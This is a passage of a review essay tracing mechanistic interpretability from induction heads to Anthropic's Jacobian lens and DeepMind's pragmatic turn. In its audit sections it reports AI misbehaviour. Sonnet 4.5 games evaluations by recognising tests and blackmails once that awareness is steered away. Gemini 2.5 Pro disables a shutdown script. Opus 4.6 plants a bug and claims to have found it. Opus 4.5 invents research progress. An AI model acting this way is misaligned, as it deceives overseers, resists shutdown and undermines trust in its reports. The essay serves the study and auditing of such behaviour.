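| Recursive letters | 91.5% | 67.9% | 86.5% | 52.9% | 84.6% |
| Word categories | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |

One per cent of this model's attention heads is only about ten. Crosbie and Shutova also tried keeping the heads but stopping them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. Accuracy on repeated letters fell to 65.3%, nearly as far as when they removed the heads.

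In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) reached a different conclusion. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a summary of the task. For example, to complete "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model has to work out that the task is to name capitals. Induction heads can't supply "Cairo" by copying, because the word isn't in the prompt.

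To find function-vector heads, researchers first average a head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the examples no longer teach the task, and insert the average into the model. If $\tilde p$ is a shuffled prompt, $\bar a$ the head's average output and $y$ the correct answer, the head's score is

$$S=f(\tilde p;\,a=\bar a)[y]-f(\tilde p)[y],$$

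where $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for $y$. A high score means that the head's output alone can partly replace the missing examples.

Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores. But most induction heads also had fairly high function-vector scores, so removing the strongest induction heads also damages the function-vector mechanism. So they repeated the ablations while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. On 19 tasks, removing the remaining induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as much harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did a lot of damage, and the gap between the effects of the two ablations grew with model size.

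The 2022 measure gave the opposite result, so the two measures evidently test different abilities. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the improvement between the 50th and 500th tokens more than removing function-vector heads did, although this difference shrank in larger models.

This explains part of the disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova, who had not spared function-vector heads. Their tasks also favoured copying, because the answers "Foo" and "Bar" were already in the prompt. Blocking attention doesn't completely separate the mechanisms either, because each label follows a colon and a function-vector head might read the labels through the same attention links.

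### Training a model to copy less

Ablations show what a trained model uses, but induction heads might still be necessary during training. Yin and Steinhardt saw many function-vector heads begin as induction heads and change later in training, but never saw the reverse. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. They suggested that induction heads, which are simpler, might help a model learn the more complex function-vector heads.

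Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether this help is needed. They trained one billion-parameter model normally and another with a loss that excluded tokens an induction head could have copied, which were 31.7% of the training tokens. After 5,000 steps, the normally trained model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the second model. A control model with the same number of tokens excluded at random scored 93.5%, so the difference came from which tokens were excluded rather than how many.

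At the end of training, the ordinary model scored 20.6% on 34 few-shot tasks that require more than copying, and the model discouraged from copying scored 19.5%. Some of the ordinary model's success came from answers that happened to appear in the examples. When the team prevented this, the ordinary model scored 15.1% and the other scored 22.1%. Both models were still poor at many of the tasks, scoring between 4% and 6% on translation, for instance. The main comparison used only one random seed, and the model discouraged from copying still had some induction heads, though they were fewer and weaker. The result therefore shows that a model can learn these tasks without the abrupt formation of many strong induction heads, but not that function-vector heads can develop with no induction heads at all.

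Copying also does not explain what better models do when an example suggests the wrong answer. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) taught models endings for made-up words, then asked for a combination that the examples had not shown. Copying the closest example gave "wug-or-um", while applying the definitions gave "wug-or-nak". Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer and eight the correct one. Size did not determine which answer a model preferred, since Pythia-12B copied and Qwen3-1.7B did not. Switching off the heads that most favoured copying shifted the balance between the two answers, but did not enable a model to produce the missing form.

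Even literal copying involves more than the heads researchers usually call induction heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that five such heads account for only 60.8% of the gain a model gets from seeing random tokens a second time. Other heads, which individually have almost no importance, account for part of the rest. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that help induction heads choose between earlier occurrences of a token by matching the wider context.

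The claim that induction heads account for *most* in-context learning therefore no longer holds for few-shot learning. It still has some support under the original measure, which Şahin and colleagues found mainly reflects copying. The importance of induction heads also varies with a model's design. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that models grown deeper during training, or with layers used repeatedly, relied on induction heads more than an ordinary model did. But in all three models it compared, removing function-vector heads still hurt few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did.

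### Superposition

Superposition is harder to test because researchers designed sparse autoencoders on the assumption that it occurs. Researchers also choose how many features an autoencoder can learn, so finding a million features in a layer with a few thousand dimensions is not enough to show that the model itself represents a million different things.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained the same autoencoder twice on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, with different random starting weights. Only 30% of the features in a dictionary of about 131,000 appeared in both. They found similar disagreement in three language models. TopK autoencoders reconstruct activations better than the older ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, but their features differed more between runs, even when the same number of features was active.

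The 30% could still support the superposition hypothesis, since it comes to about 39,000 features, nearly ten times the 4,096 dimensions of the layer's output. But reproducible features may partly reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned to compute with. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders can get similar interpretability scores on trained and random networks. A random network has learned nothing, so a high score alone can't show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned.

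This seems to contradict the comparison by Marks and two colleagues, whose random network gave at best single-token features. The results may be compatible, since an automated labeller can easily describe and predict a feature that fires on the word "the". A score based on how well a label predicts activations is no higher for a feature just because it is abstract.

Superposition remains an assumption because the main evidence for it in large models comes from tools that would produce overcomplete dictionaries even if the hypothesis were false.

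The claim that *some* features are directions has better support. In the steering experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet and the rhyme experiments on Haiku, researchers correctly predicted the effect of changing a direction from what it seemed to represent, which confirms this version of the claim. Numbers are an important exception, so the claim doesn't extend to every feature.

### Curve detectors and universality

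Liv Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1 and found more curve detectors in the early layers that had not been visible in individual neurons. Some of these filled gaps between the orientations covered by the original curve detectors.

Cammarata's team was therefore right that InceptionV1 detects curves, but its list of neurons was incomplete. Single neurons were a convenient place to find curve detectors, but curve detectors also existed elsewhere in the model. The finding counts as dropped under the report's grades because work on production language models doesn't rely on it, although the original result has held up.

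Universality is the claim that different networks form similar features and circuits. Its clearest success is induction heads, which researchers have found in several families of language model. Yin and Steinhardt nevertheless argue that their results count against strong versions of universality. Induction heads and function-vector heads both matter for few-shot learning in their smallest model, but function-vector heads matter far more in larger ones, so the same kind of head can differ in importance between models.

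The universality of learned features is hard to test while dictionaries for the *same* model disagree. If a feature appears in Llama's dictionary and not in Gemma's, the models may differ, or their autoencoders may just have divided up the activations differently. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to break up activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. Comparing larger units, such as subspaces, may work better. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that separately trained autoencoders can disagree about individual features while covering much the same subspaces.

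Universality is thus confirmed for a few mechanisms and dropped as a claim that a mechanism will be equally important in every model.

### Do circuits survive a change of model or task?

Hu and colleagues draw a similar distinction for circuits. They cite two studies from 2024 in which a circuit's algorithm stayed roughly the same across training, tasks and model sizes even though the components that carried it out changed. In one, Curt Tigges and others followed several circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They found that a different attention head could take over a step without changing the overall algorithm.

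In the other, Jack Merullo and others found the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium and compared it with the circuit for a different task, naming the colour of an object from a list. The two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads, so the IOI circuit looks less like a special solution to one sentence pattern. "Name mover" may also be too narrow a label for heads that can move colours.

Better tools have also changed the explanation of the original circuit. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on attention outputs and found that the IOI team's account of the position signal was incomplete. The signal seems to depend on whether a name comes before or after "and", not on its position as such. The two always went together in the original sentences. Patching could show that something about position mattered, but nobody had thought to vary "and" separately.

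*HeadVis* found a related problem with a head in Haiku that Anthropic had previously identified as helping to answer multiple-choice questions. The head attends to the option marked as correct, much like the "correct letter" heads in Chinchilla. But on ordinary text, none of the Haiku head's strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. It seems to attend to earlier content that is about to become relevant again, including which speaker's turn comes next. Luger and colleagues think it probably has one general function, but couldn't describe it precisely enough to test.

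Another head in Haiku has several unrelated functions. Researchers first noticed it because it helps track the width of a line of text. It also connects the pieces of long words and the two tokens that make up a year, attending from "776" to "1" in 1776. The team could not have found these other functions by studying line width alone. The head responds strongly to years only up to 1986, which the team did not predict from the head's features but discovered by trying every year in a fixed prompt. A circuit can therefore be accurate for the prompts researchers used and still misleadingly describe its parts.

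Researchers still assume the IOI circuit is correct and have used it to check the results of ACDC and other circuit-finding methods. The larger models in which they have recovered its algorithm are still small by current standards.

### Two accounts of addition

In 2023, Neel Nanda and others trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means dividing the sum by 113 and keeping the remainder. They found that the network used trigonometry to turn each number into an angle, add the angles and get the answer from their sum, much as one adds hours on a clock.

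For a frequency $k$, let $w=2\pi k/113$. The network represents $a$ and $b$ by the cosines and sines of $wa$ and $wb$. It can combine them with the identity

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb,$$

and a similar identity for the sine. It then gives every possible answer $c$ a score proportional to

$$\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The score is highest when $c$ is the correct remainder, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. With only one frequency, the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network adds the scores for several frequencies. Different wrong answers score high at each frequency, so the correct answer's total is clearly the highest.

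The last digit of a sum follows modular arithmetic, even though ordinary addition doesn't. If the digits 0 to 9 are spaced 36° apart around a circle, starting with 0 at 0°, then 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, a full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 6 + 9.

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found signs of this method in open language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. The models represent a number $n$ approximately by its size together with positions on several circles:

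$$\Big(n,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{T},\dots\Big),\qquad T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100.$$

Moving around a circle while the size increases traces a helix. According to Ameisen and colleagues' summary of the result, keeping only the circular and size parts of the representation preserved much of the models' ability to add.

A helix is also a counterexample to the claim that all features are single directions. On the circle for last digits, 3 and 7 have the same cosine, −0.31, so measuring along that direction alone can't distinguish them. Other pairs have the same sine, so the model needs both dimensions to identify the digit.

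Attribution graphs for Haiku show a very different method, which appears to combine a rough estimate with a lookup table for last digits and involves no apparent trigonometry. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, one set of features estimated the size of the answer. Another set included a feature for any pair of numbers ending in 6 and 9, which promoted answers ending in 5. Together, the two sets led to 95.

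### Why the accounts may be compatible

A sparse dictionary could produce these lookup features even if the model had placed digits on a circle. Suppose a feature reads the circle for the last digit $n$ and has the activation

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(36^\circ(n-6))-0.9\big).$$

The feature is active for 6, where the cosine is 1, but not for 5 and 7, where the cosine is 0.81 and falls below the threshold. It will therefore appear to be a simple detector for numbers that end in 6. Ten such features could cover the circle, and 55 could cover every pair of last digits if their order didn't matter. Training rewards a dictionary for having few features active at once, which favors describing the circle by points like these.

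Ameisen and colleagues similarly describe their features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the method Kantamneni and Tegmark found. Some important features also resemble neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark could describe by adding several waves and applying a threshold. Others, such as features for numbers beginning with 95, do not fit the trigonometric account, so the account may be incomplete even for a model that uses the method.

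The methods also suit different questions. A graph, which Lindsey and colleagues compare to a program's "execution trace", shows how a model adds two particular numbers. The helix appears only when researchers compare the representations of many numbers. Merging graphs from many sums might reveal the common pattern, but this is harder when the transcoder has already split the geometry into separate features.

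The findings could still conflict. Adding angles would be a poor explanation of Haiku's arithmetic if researchers could remove its answer for numbers ending in 6 and 9 without changing its answers for 5 and 9 or for 7 and 9, because neighbouring digits lie close together on a circle. Haiku may also add differently from the models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix.

Features can be mislabeled even in this unusually clear case. Ameisen's team, judging from text examples alone, thought one feature represented answers ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They found the mistake by testing every possible sum, but nobody can test every possible request that a model might refuse.

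| Finding | Original evidence | Later test | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads match a token and copy what followed it | Two-layer attention-only models | Feature interventions in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Confirmed |
| Induction heads account for most in-context learning | Ablations in small models, timing in larger ones | Ablations in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and training that discourages copying | Dropped for few-shot learning |
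| Networks store features in superposition | Toy models | Repeated autoencoder training on Llama 3 8B, and autoencoders on random networks | Kept as an assumption |
| Features are directions | InceptionV1 | Steering in Claude models, and the number helix | Confirmed for some features, dropped for all |
| Individual neurons detect curves | InceptionV1 | Sparse autoencoders on the same network | Dropped from use, but not refuted |
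| Similar features and circuits form in different models | Four image classifiers | Induction heads in several model families, and ablations at different sizes | Confirmed for a few mechanisms, dropped in its strong form |
| The IOI circuit | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium, Pythia models and a second task | Kept as an assumption |
| Models add by trigonometry | One-layer transformer | Helix in models of 6 to 8 billion parameters, and lookup features in Haiku | Confirmed in part |

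## Simpler methods and practical uses, 2025–2026

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then tested whether they helped with a task that people outside interpretability care about. Redwood had come to insist on this kind of comparison after its own disappointments. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including people who had built Gemma Scope, reported that a much simpler method worked better on the task.

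### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

The task was to detect harmful intent in messages to a chatbot. The simpler method was a linear probe, a classifier that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each dimension of the model's activations. If $x$ is the activation vector, the two methods score a message as

$$s_{\text{probe}}=w\cdot x+b,\qquad s_{\text{SAE}}=\sum_{i\in K}c_i f_i(x)+b',$$

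where $w$, $b$, $c_i$ and $b'$ are learned numbers, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $K$ is a small set of features from the autoencoder.

The team expected the second method to work better on unfamiliar messages. A probe with thousands of weights can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A few features for things like violence or danger should still work when those differences are absent.

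The team trained the classifiers on Gemma 2 9B's activations for 4,046 prompts. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, text meant to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Some harmless requests contained harmful-looking text but asked only for a word count. The team then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks, such as repeating a text in capitals.

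The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on the new ones. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. No single autoencoder feature could fit the training data. About 20 features together were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

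One cause was that the reconstruction lost information. A linear probe trained on the reconstructed activations scored 0.002 lower than the original probe on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower on new ones.

It is less clear how much this counts against sparse autoencoders in general. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would do badly. The experiment tested the idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and that idea could be wrong however good the features are. Smith and colleagues became unsure whether an ideal autoencoder should beat a probe here.

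The comparison was also slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because the team had used them to clean the data. One of the features that best separated the two original sets responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed such differences before the final test, which presumably helped the linear probe too.

Other work supports this result. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Subhash Kantamneni and others, found that autoencoder features sometimes did best on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. Simple methods could also find flaws in a dataset. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same researchers, who had wanted the autoencoders to do better, describe how promising results repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline.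 However, Smith and colleagues cite a study by Bricken and others in which autoencoders were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology, where the relevant information may be spread across a prompt.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on synthetic data, where researchers know the true features. Three of four current designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, though they explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Sharkey's team had achieved nearly perfect recovery on synthetic data in 2022, so good recovery on one synthetic dataset evidently doesn't guarantee good recovery on another.

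DeepMind's team cut back its basic research on autoencoders after these results. It still used them for exploratory work, such as investigating strange behaviour when researchers don't yet know what to look for.

### One pair of prompts

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from late 2025, applied the same reasoning to the team's whole programme. The team no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. It would start from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, choose a measurable task on current models as a proxy for that problem, and try the simplest methods first. Researchers exploring an idea out of curiosity would aim to get a promising result within two weeks and otherwise drop it.

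Small models were no longer the default subject of study. The team thinks GPT-2 small differs so much from current frontier models that studying it may turn up quirks that don't generalise, and asks for a stronger justification before using that model. The team also lists old obstacles to complete explanations, including the reconstruction error of learned dictionaries and models' tendency to compensate for missing components, as GPT-2 small's backup heads do.

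The programme's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Anthropic measured a rate of 0% on its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, but Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team therefore used steering to try to reduce this awareness.

In the simplest version of the method, a researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in the property of interest, here whether the situation looks like a test. If $h_{\text{test}}$ and $h_{\text{real}}$ are the activations at one layer, the steering vector and the altered activation are

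$$v=h_{\text{test}}-h_{\text{real}},\qquad h'=h-\alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With a vector from a single pair of prompts, the measured rate of misalignment rose to roughly 8%. Autoencoder features did no better, by DeepMind's account, even though researchers had hoped that dictionaries would supply cleaner directions than this.

The 8% may not be Sonnet's true rate of misbehaviour, because steering can have side effects and the result depends on the vector. Only some of the vectors that stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests also made it blackmail anyone. Still, the experiment shows that the original 0% was misleading.

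Google DeepMind says interpretability researchers were right for this project, even though it was not mechanistic interpretability, because working with model internals "is a skill we have built". It also cites their experience in explaining puzzling behaviour and testing competing hypotheses. The team is describing its own strengths while explaining a change of direction, so this isn't neutral evidence. People without a background in circuits had also developed steering methods. Still, the steering experiment needed people who could intervene on a production model and tell a real effect from a broken model, though it used none of the field's detailed findings about circuits.

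In another of DeepMind's examples, the researchers relied on prompts and the model's written reasoning, without examining its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. Its reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the researchers edited the prompt to make clear that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied. DeepMind compares planning such an edit to designing a patching experiment, since both require changing one thing while ruling out other explanations.

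Lindsey's team works somewhat differently, exploring a behaviour first and using a measurable task mainly as a final check. The steering project began when someone wondered what would happen if Sonnet believed it was in real use. DeepMind thinks this approach suits a team with early access to new models and good judgement about what to pursue, but doesn't recommend it to most researchers.

### The Jacobian lens

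In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.), which introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. The method lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. It takes only slightly more compute than steering and, unlike steering, doesn't require researchers to choose a concept in advance.

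An older method, the logit lens, multiplies an activation from the middle of a model by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, as if it were already the final residual stream. Lieberum's team had read the outputs of Chinchilla's components in a similar way. This works fairly well in late layers, but early layers represent things differently. The Jacobian lens corrects for this by estimating how a small change at layer $\ell$ alters the final residual stream:

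$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here $t$ is the position of the change, $t'$ is the same position or a later one, and "norm" is the usual rescaling. The average is over positions and 1,000 prompts. If $J_\ell$ left its input unchanged, the result would be the logit lens.

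Attribution patching also relies on gradients, but it estimates what happens on one prompt. The lens averages over many prompts, so it picks out what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say. For example, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2-2$ in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, it showed the rest of the word.

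To test whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet to think of an item in a category and name it. They then swapped the direction for the item it chose, such as soccer, with the direction for another, such as rugby. The new item was among the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials after the swap.

The researchers also found vectors for concepts by a different method and split each into a combination of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The combination held only 6–7% of the variance. When they scaled both parts to the same size, so that swapping either changed the activations equally strongly, swapping the combination succeeded in 59% of trials and swapping the remainder in 5%. This is strong evidence that the lens directions have a special role in what Sonnet reports.

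The role extends beyond reports. Anthropic explains in its summary that once "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Removing the ten strongest lens directions across a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. The researchers compare this with the global workspace theory of consciousness, but the method's usefulness for interpretability doesn't depend on that comparison.

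The lens uses several ideas from the circuits period. One is that the residual stream is a shared channel, as Elhage's team described it in 2021. The lens has more directions than the stream has dimensions. The paper describes these directions as a subset of the model's features under the superposition hypothesis, but doesn't test that hypothesis separately.

The paper also uses the OV circuit to find attention heads that pass lens directions between tokens. For each head, the researchers calculated how much $W_{OV}$ amplifies these directions and whether the output for each direction most resembles that same direction. The second measure resembles the 2021 test for heads that copy. Switching off the top 1% of heads in the relevant layers cut the rate at which Sonnet reported a planted concept from 54% to 9%. Switching off random heads in the same layers did not reduce it.

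Nanda reviewed the work for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of invited responses. He points out that the lens shows a model's intermediate variables but not the algorithm that computes them. For example, it can show that Sonnet reached "nine" before "seven", but not how Sonnet squared three. The lens also misses concepts that don't correspond to a single token.

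Nanda and two students tried to replicate the results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping lens directions weakly affected the model's reports, and several other tests worked. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because of experimental error or because Qwen is less capable. On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so that test gave no clear evidence of step-by-step reasoning.

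The lens took little data and compute to build. Nanda's group used 25 short prompts for its main replication. A version for a 397-billion-parameter model, built from four prompts, took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs and seemed to work reasonably well. Cross-layer transcoders take far more compute to train, but they also let researchers trace computations.

### Audits of production models

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to cases from Anthropic's audits of its models. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant, and the emails reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. While Sonnet read them, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional".

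The team then removed the directions for about 30 words connected with tests and fiction. The share of Sonnet's responses that described the situation as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 of 180 responses. In most of the other responses, Sonnet still refused on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour didn't depend only on recognising the test.

Nanda's commentary suggests that removing a direction for "test" in this experiment may simply stop the model from writing the word. Sonnet reasons in writing before it acts, so omitting a sentence about being tested could change its decision even if the intervention had no effect on any judgement it makes without writing it down. Nanda still expects part of the effect to be real, and says he would become moderately more suspicious that a model had recognised a test if the lens indicated it.

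Nanda was more impressed by a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's published report on the model's testing. An automated auditor gave Opus invented search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. Opus ignored them and instead reported progress in interpretability that it had made up. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at the search results, which suggests that Opus had interpreted the results as an attempt to manipulate it. He says he wouldn't have thought of this explanation on first reading.

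In cases from the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, the lens often added less. In one case, Opus was asked to find a bug in some code, failed, then inserted one and claimed to have found it. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" as it began to add the bug. These readings help locate the decision, but an auditor could catch the deception by reading Opus's changes to the code.

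These analyses were much shallower than the early circuits work. The researchers read or changed a few directions, without tracing how the model had produced them or explaining most of its activations. This fits Greenblatt's view that success in auditing games requires only a shallow understanding. The steering result also supports this view, since a vector made from two prompts did at least as well as dictionaries that took far more work.

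But a steering vector is useful only to someone who already suspects the problem. Methods that need no labelled examples can suggest explanations nobody has considered, which is the main argument for both sparse autoencoders and the Jacobian lens. DeepMind accepts this argument and says autoencoders have helped to find hidden goals and unexpected planning. The prompt-injection case also supports it, but the lens that found it is a simple tool, so the case gives little reason to think that auditors need a complete account of a model.

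According to Nanda's commentary, the lens did moderately better than autoencoders in some settings in an experiment with an automated auditor. It was worse at explaining why models switched language or exploited flaws in their reward. He would use the lens to generate hypotheses, but he expects many to be false alarms and would want other evidence before believing any of them.

### The case for complete explanations

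Some critics think the original aim was a mistake. In *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability* (May 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that large networks are complex systems and that nobody should expect to reduce them to mechanisms simple enough for a person to understand. They would start with the representations and behaviour of the whole model and work down only where that helps. A steering vector for test awareness is much closer to this approach than to the circuits programme. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) still cites their article more than a year later.

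In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei argued that interpretability should be more ambitious and aim for something like a brain scan for AI systems. He wrote that Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The limits of current audits lend his argument some support. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a model might carry out a well-practised form of misbehaviour automatically, without using the representations their lens can read, so finding nothing with the lens can't rule out misbehaviour. Complete explanations might rule it out, although Greenblatt doubts that too.

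OpenAI has gone back to small models in the hope of explaining their circuits fully. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

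This revives the idea of training models without superposition, which Bricken's team had given up. Gao's team tries to do it by restricting connections, because a neuron that can read from and write to only a few places can less easily share a concept with many others.

To find circuits, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss below a fixed level when every other node was held at its average value. A node is a very small part of the model, such as one neuron or one number in an attention head's key. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same overall loss.

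In one task the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early neuron is positive on both kinds of quotation mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. An attention head uses the first as its key and the second as its value. Its output at the end of the string is therefore roughly

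$$\sum_j A_j v_j,\qquad v_j=\begin{cases}+1&\text{for a double mark}\\-1&\text{for a single mark,}\end{cases}$$

where nearly all the attention $A_j$ goes to the opening mark. (The values are simplified.) A positive result promotes a double mark and a negative one a single mark. The division of labour is the same as between the QK and OV circuits, but here a person can follow it down to individual weights.

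Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding tokens, and a later head tests whether the average is high enough. Two opening brackets would average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, even with the whole network intact. Dense models of similar ability also failed on such lists.

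This prediction is better evidence than the size of the circuits. The researchers also showed that removing a circuit's few nodes badly damaged performance. But holding the other nodes at their averages is a lenient test of whether a circuit is sufficient, as causal scrubbing of the IOI circuit had shown. The three circuits they explained by hand looked simple, and each took about a day to explain.

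*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights in OpenAI's model. It also compared a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and used Pythia-70m as another dense control. A substantial fraction of the remaining weights in the sparse models had an understandable function, far more than in the dense ones. Reading weights directly, as the vision team did, works again, but on networks trained to make it possible.

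How to get from these networks to production models is still unsolved. Making a sparse model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made it both more capable and easier to interpret. But Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such inefficient models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones.

They also tried training a sparse model to match the internal computation of an existing dense one. Small networks called bridges convert each model's activations into the other's before every attention and MLP layer. Training rewards the pair for reproducing the dense model's predictions even when the calculation switches from one model to the other partway through. If this worked on a large model, researchers could read the sparse version's weights to explain the dense one, but the results so far are preliminary.

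## Who moved, and where the newcomers came from, 2020–2026

Distill credits nine people with its series on InceptionV1. Two of them, Chris Olah and Shan Carter, also co-wrote Anthropic's 2025 paper on attribution graphs, which has 27 authors. None of the nine co-wrote Anthropic's July 2026 paper on the Jacobian lens. If the people who studied small models taught others in person what they had learned, they mostly taught colleagues who joined later.

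### Six author lists

The table shows how many authors the Distill series and five Anthropic papers have in common. The Anthropic papers cover the mathematics of small transformers (2021), toy models of superposition (2022), sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer (2023), attribution graphs (2025) and the Jacobian lens (2026).

| List | Authors | Shared with 2020 | Shared with 2021 | Shared with 2022 | Shared with 2023 | Shared with 2025 |
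|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill series, 2020 | 9 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Elhage and colleagues, 2021 | 25 | 1 | – | – | – | – |
| Elhage and colleagues, 2022 | 16 | 1 | 9 | – | – | – |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | 24 | 2 | 5 | 6 | – | – |
| Ameisen and colleagues, 2025 | 27 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 10 | – |
| Gurnee and colleagues, 2026 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

The six lists name 79 people, 49 of whom are on only one. Olah is on five lists, Tom Henighan on four, and Carter, Tom Conerly and Joshua Batson on three each. Adly Templeton and Conerly, listed first and second on the 2024 paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, are each on both the 2023 and 2025 lists.

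From 2022 onwards, between a quarter and just over half of each paper's authors had also been on the previous paper. Over longer periods, the overlap nearly disappears. The 2026 paper shares only Batson with the 2023 paper, and no one with the three before that. A way of working could still have passed from Olah to Batson and from Batson to the newer authors, but author lists can't show whether it did.

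The core contributors changed faster than the author lists as a whole. In 2021 the core research contributors were Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda and Catherine Olsson. Elhage and Olsson were core contributors again in 2022, but none of the three is an author of the 2023 paper. Its five core contributors were all new to these lists. Two of them, Batson and Brian Chen, were also among the eight core contributors in 2025.

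### What the lists miss

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) does not list Olah as an author, but it thanks him and Kelley Rivoire for their organisational leadership. It also thanks Conerly and Adam Jermyn for helping to review the paper and Chen for helping to publish it. Conerly, Jermyn and Chen were all on the 2023 list, so the last row of the table exaggerates the break.

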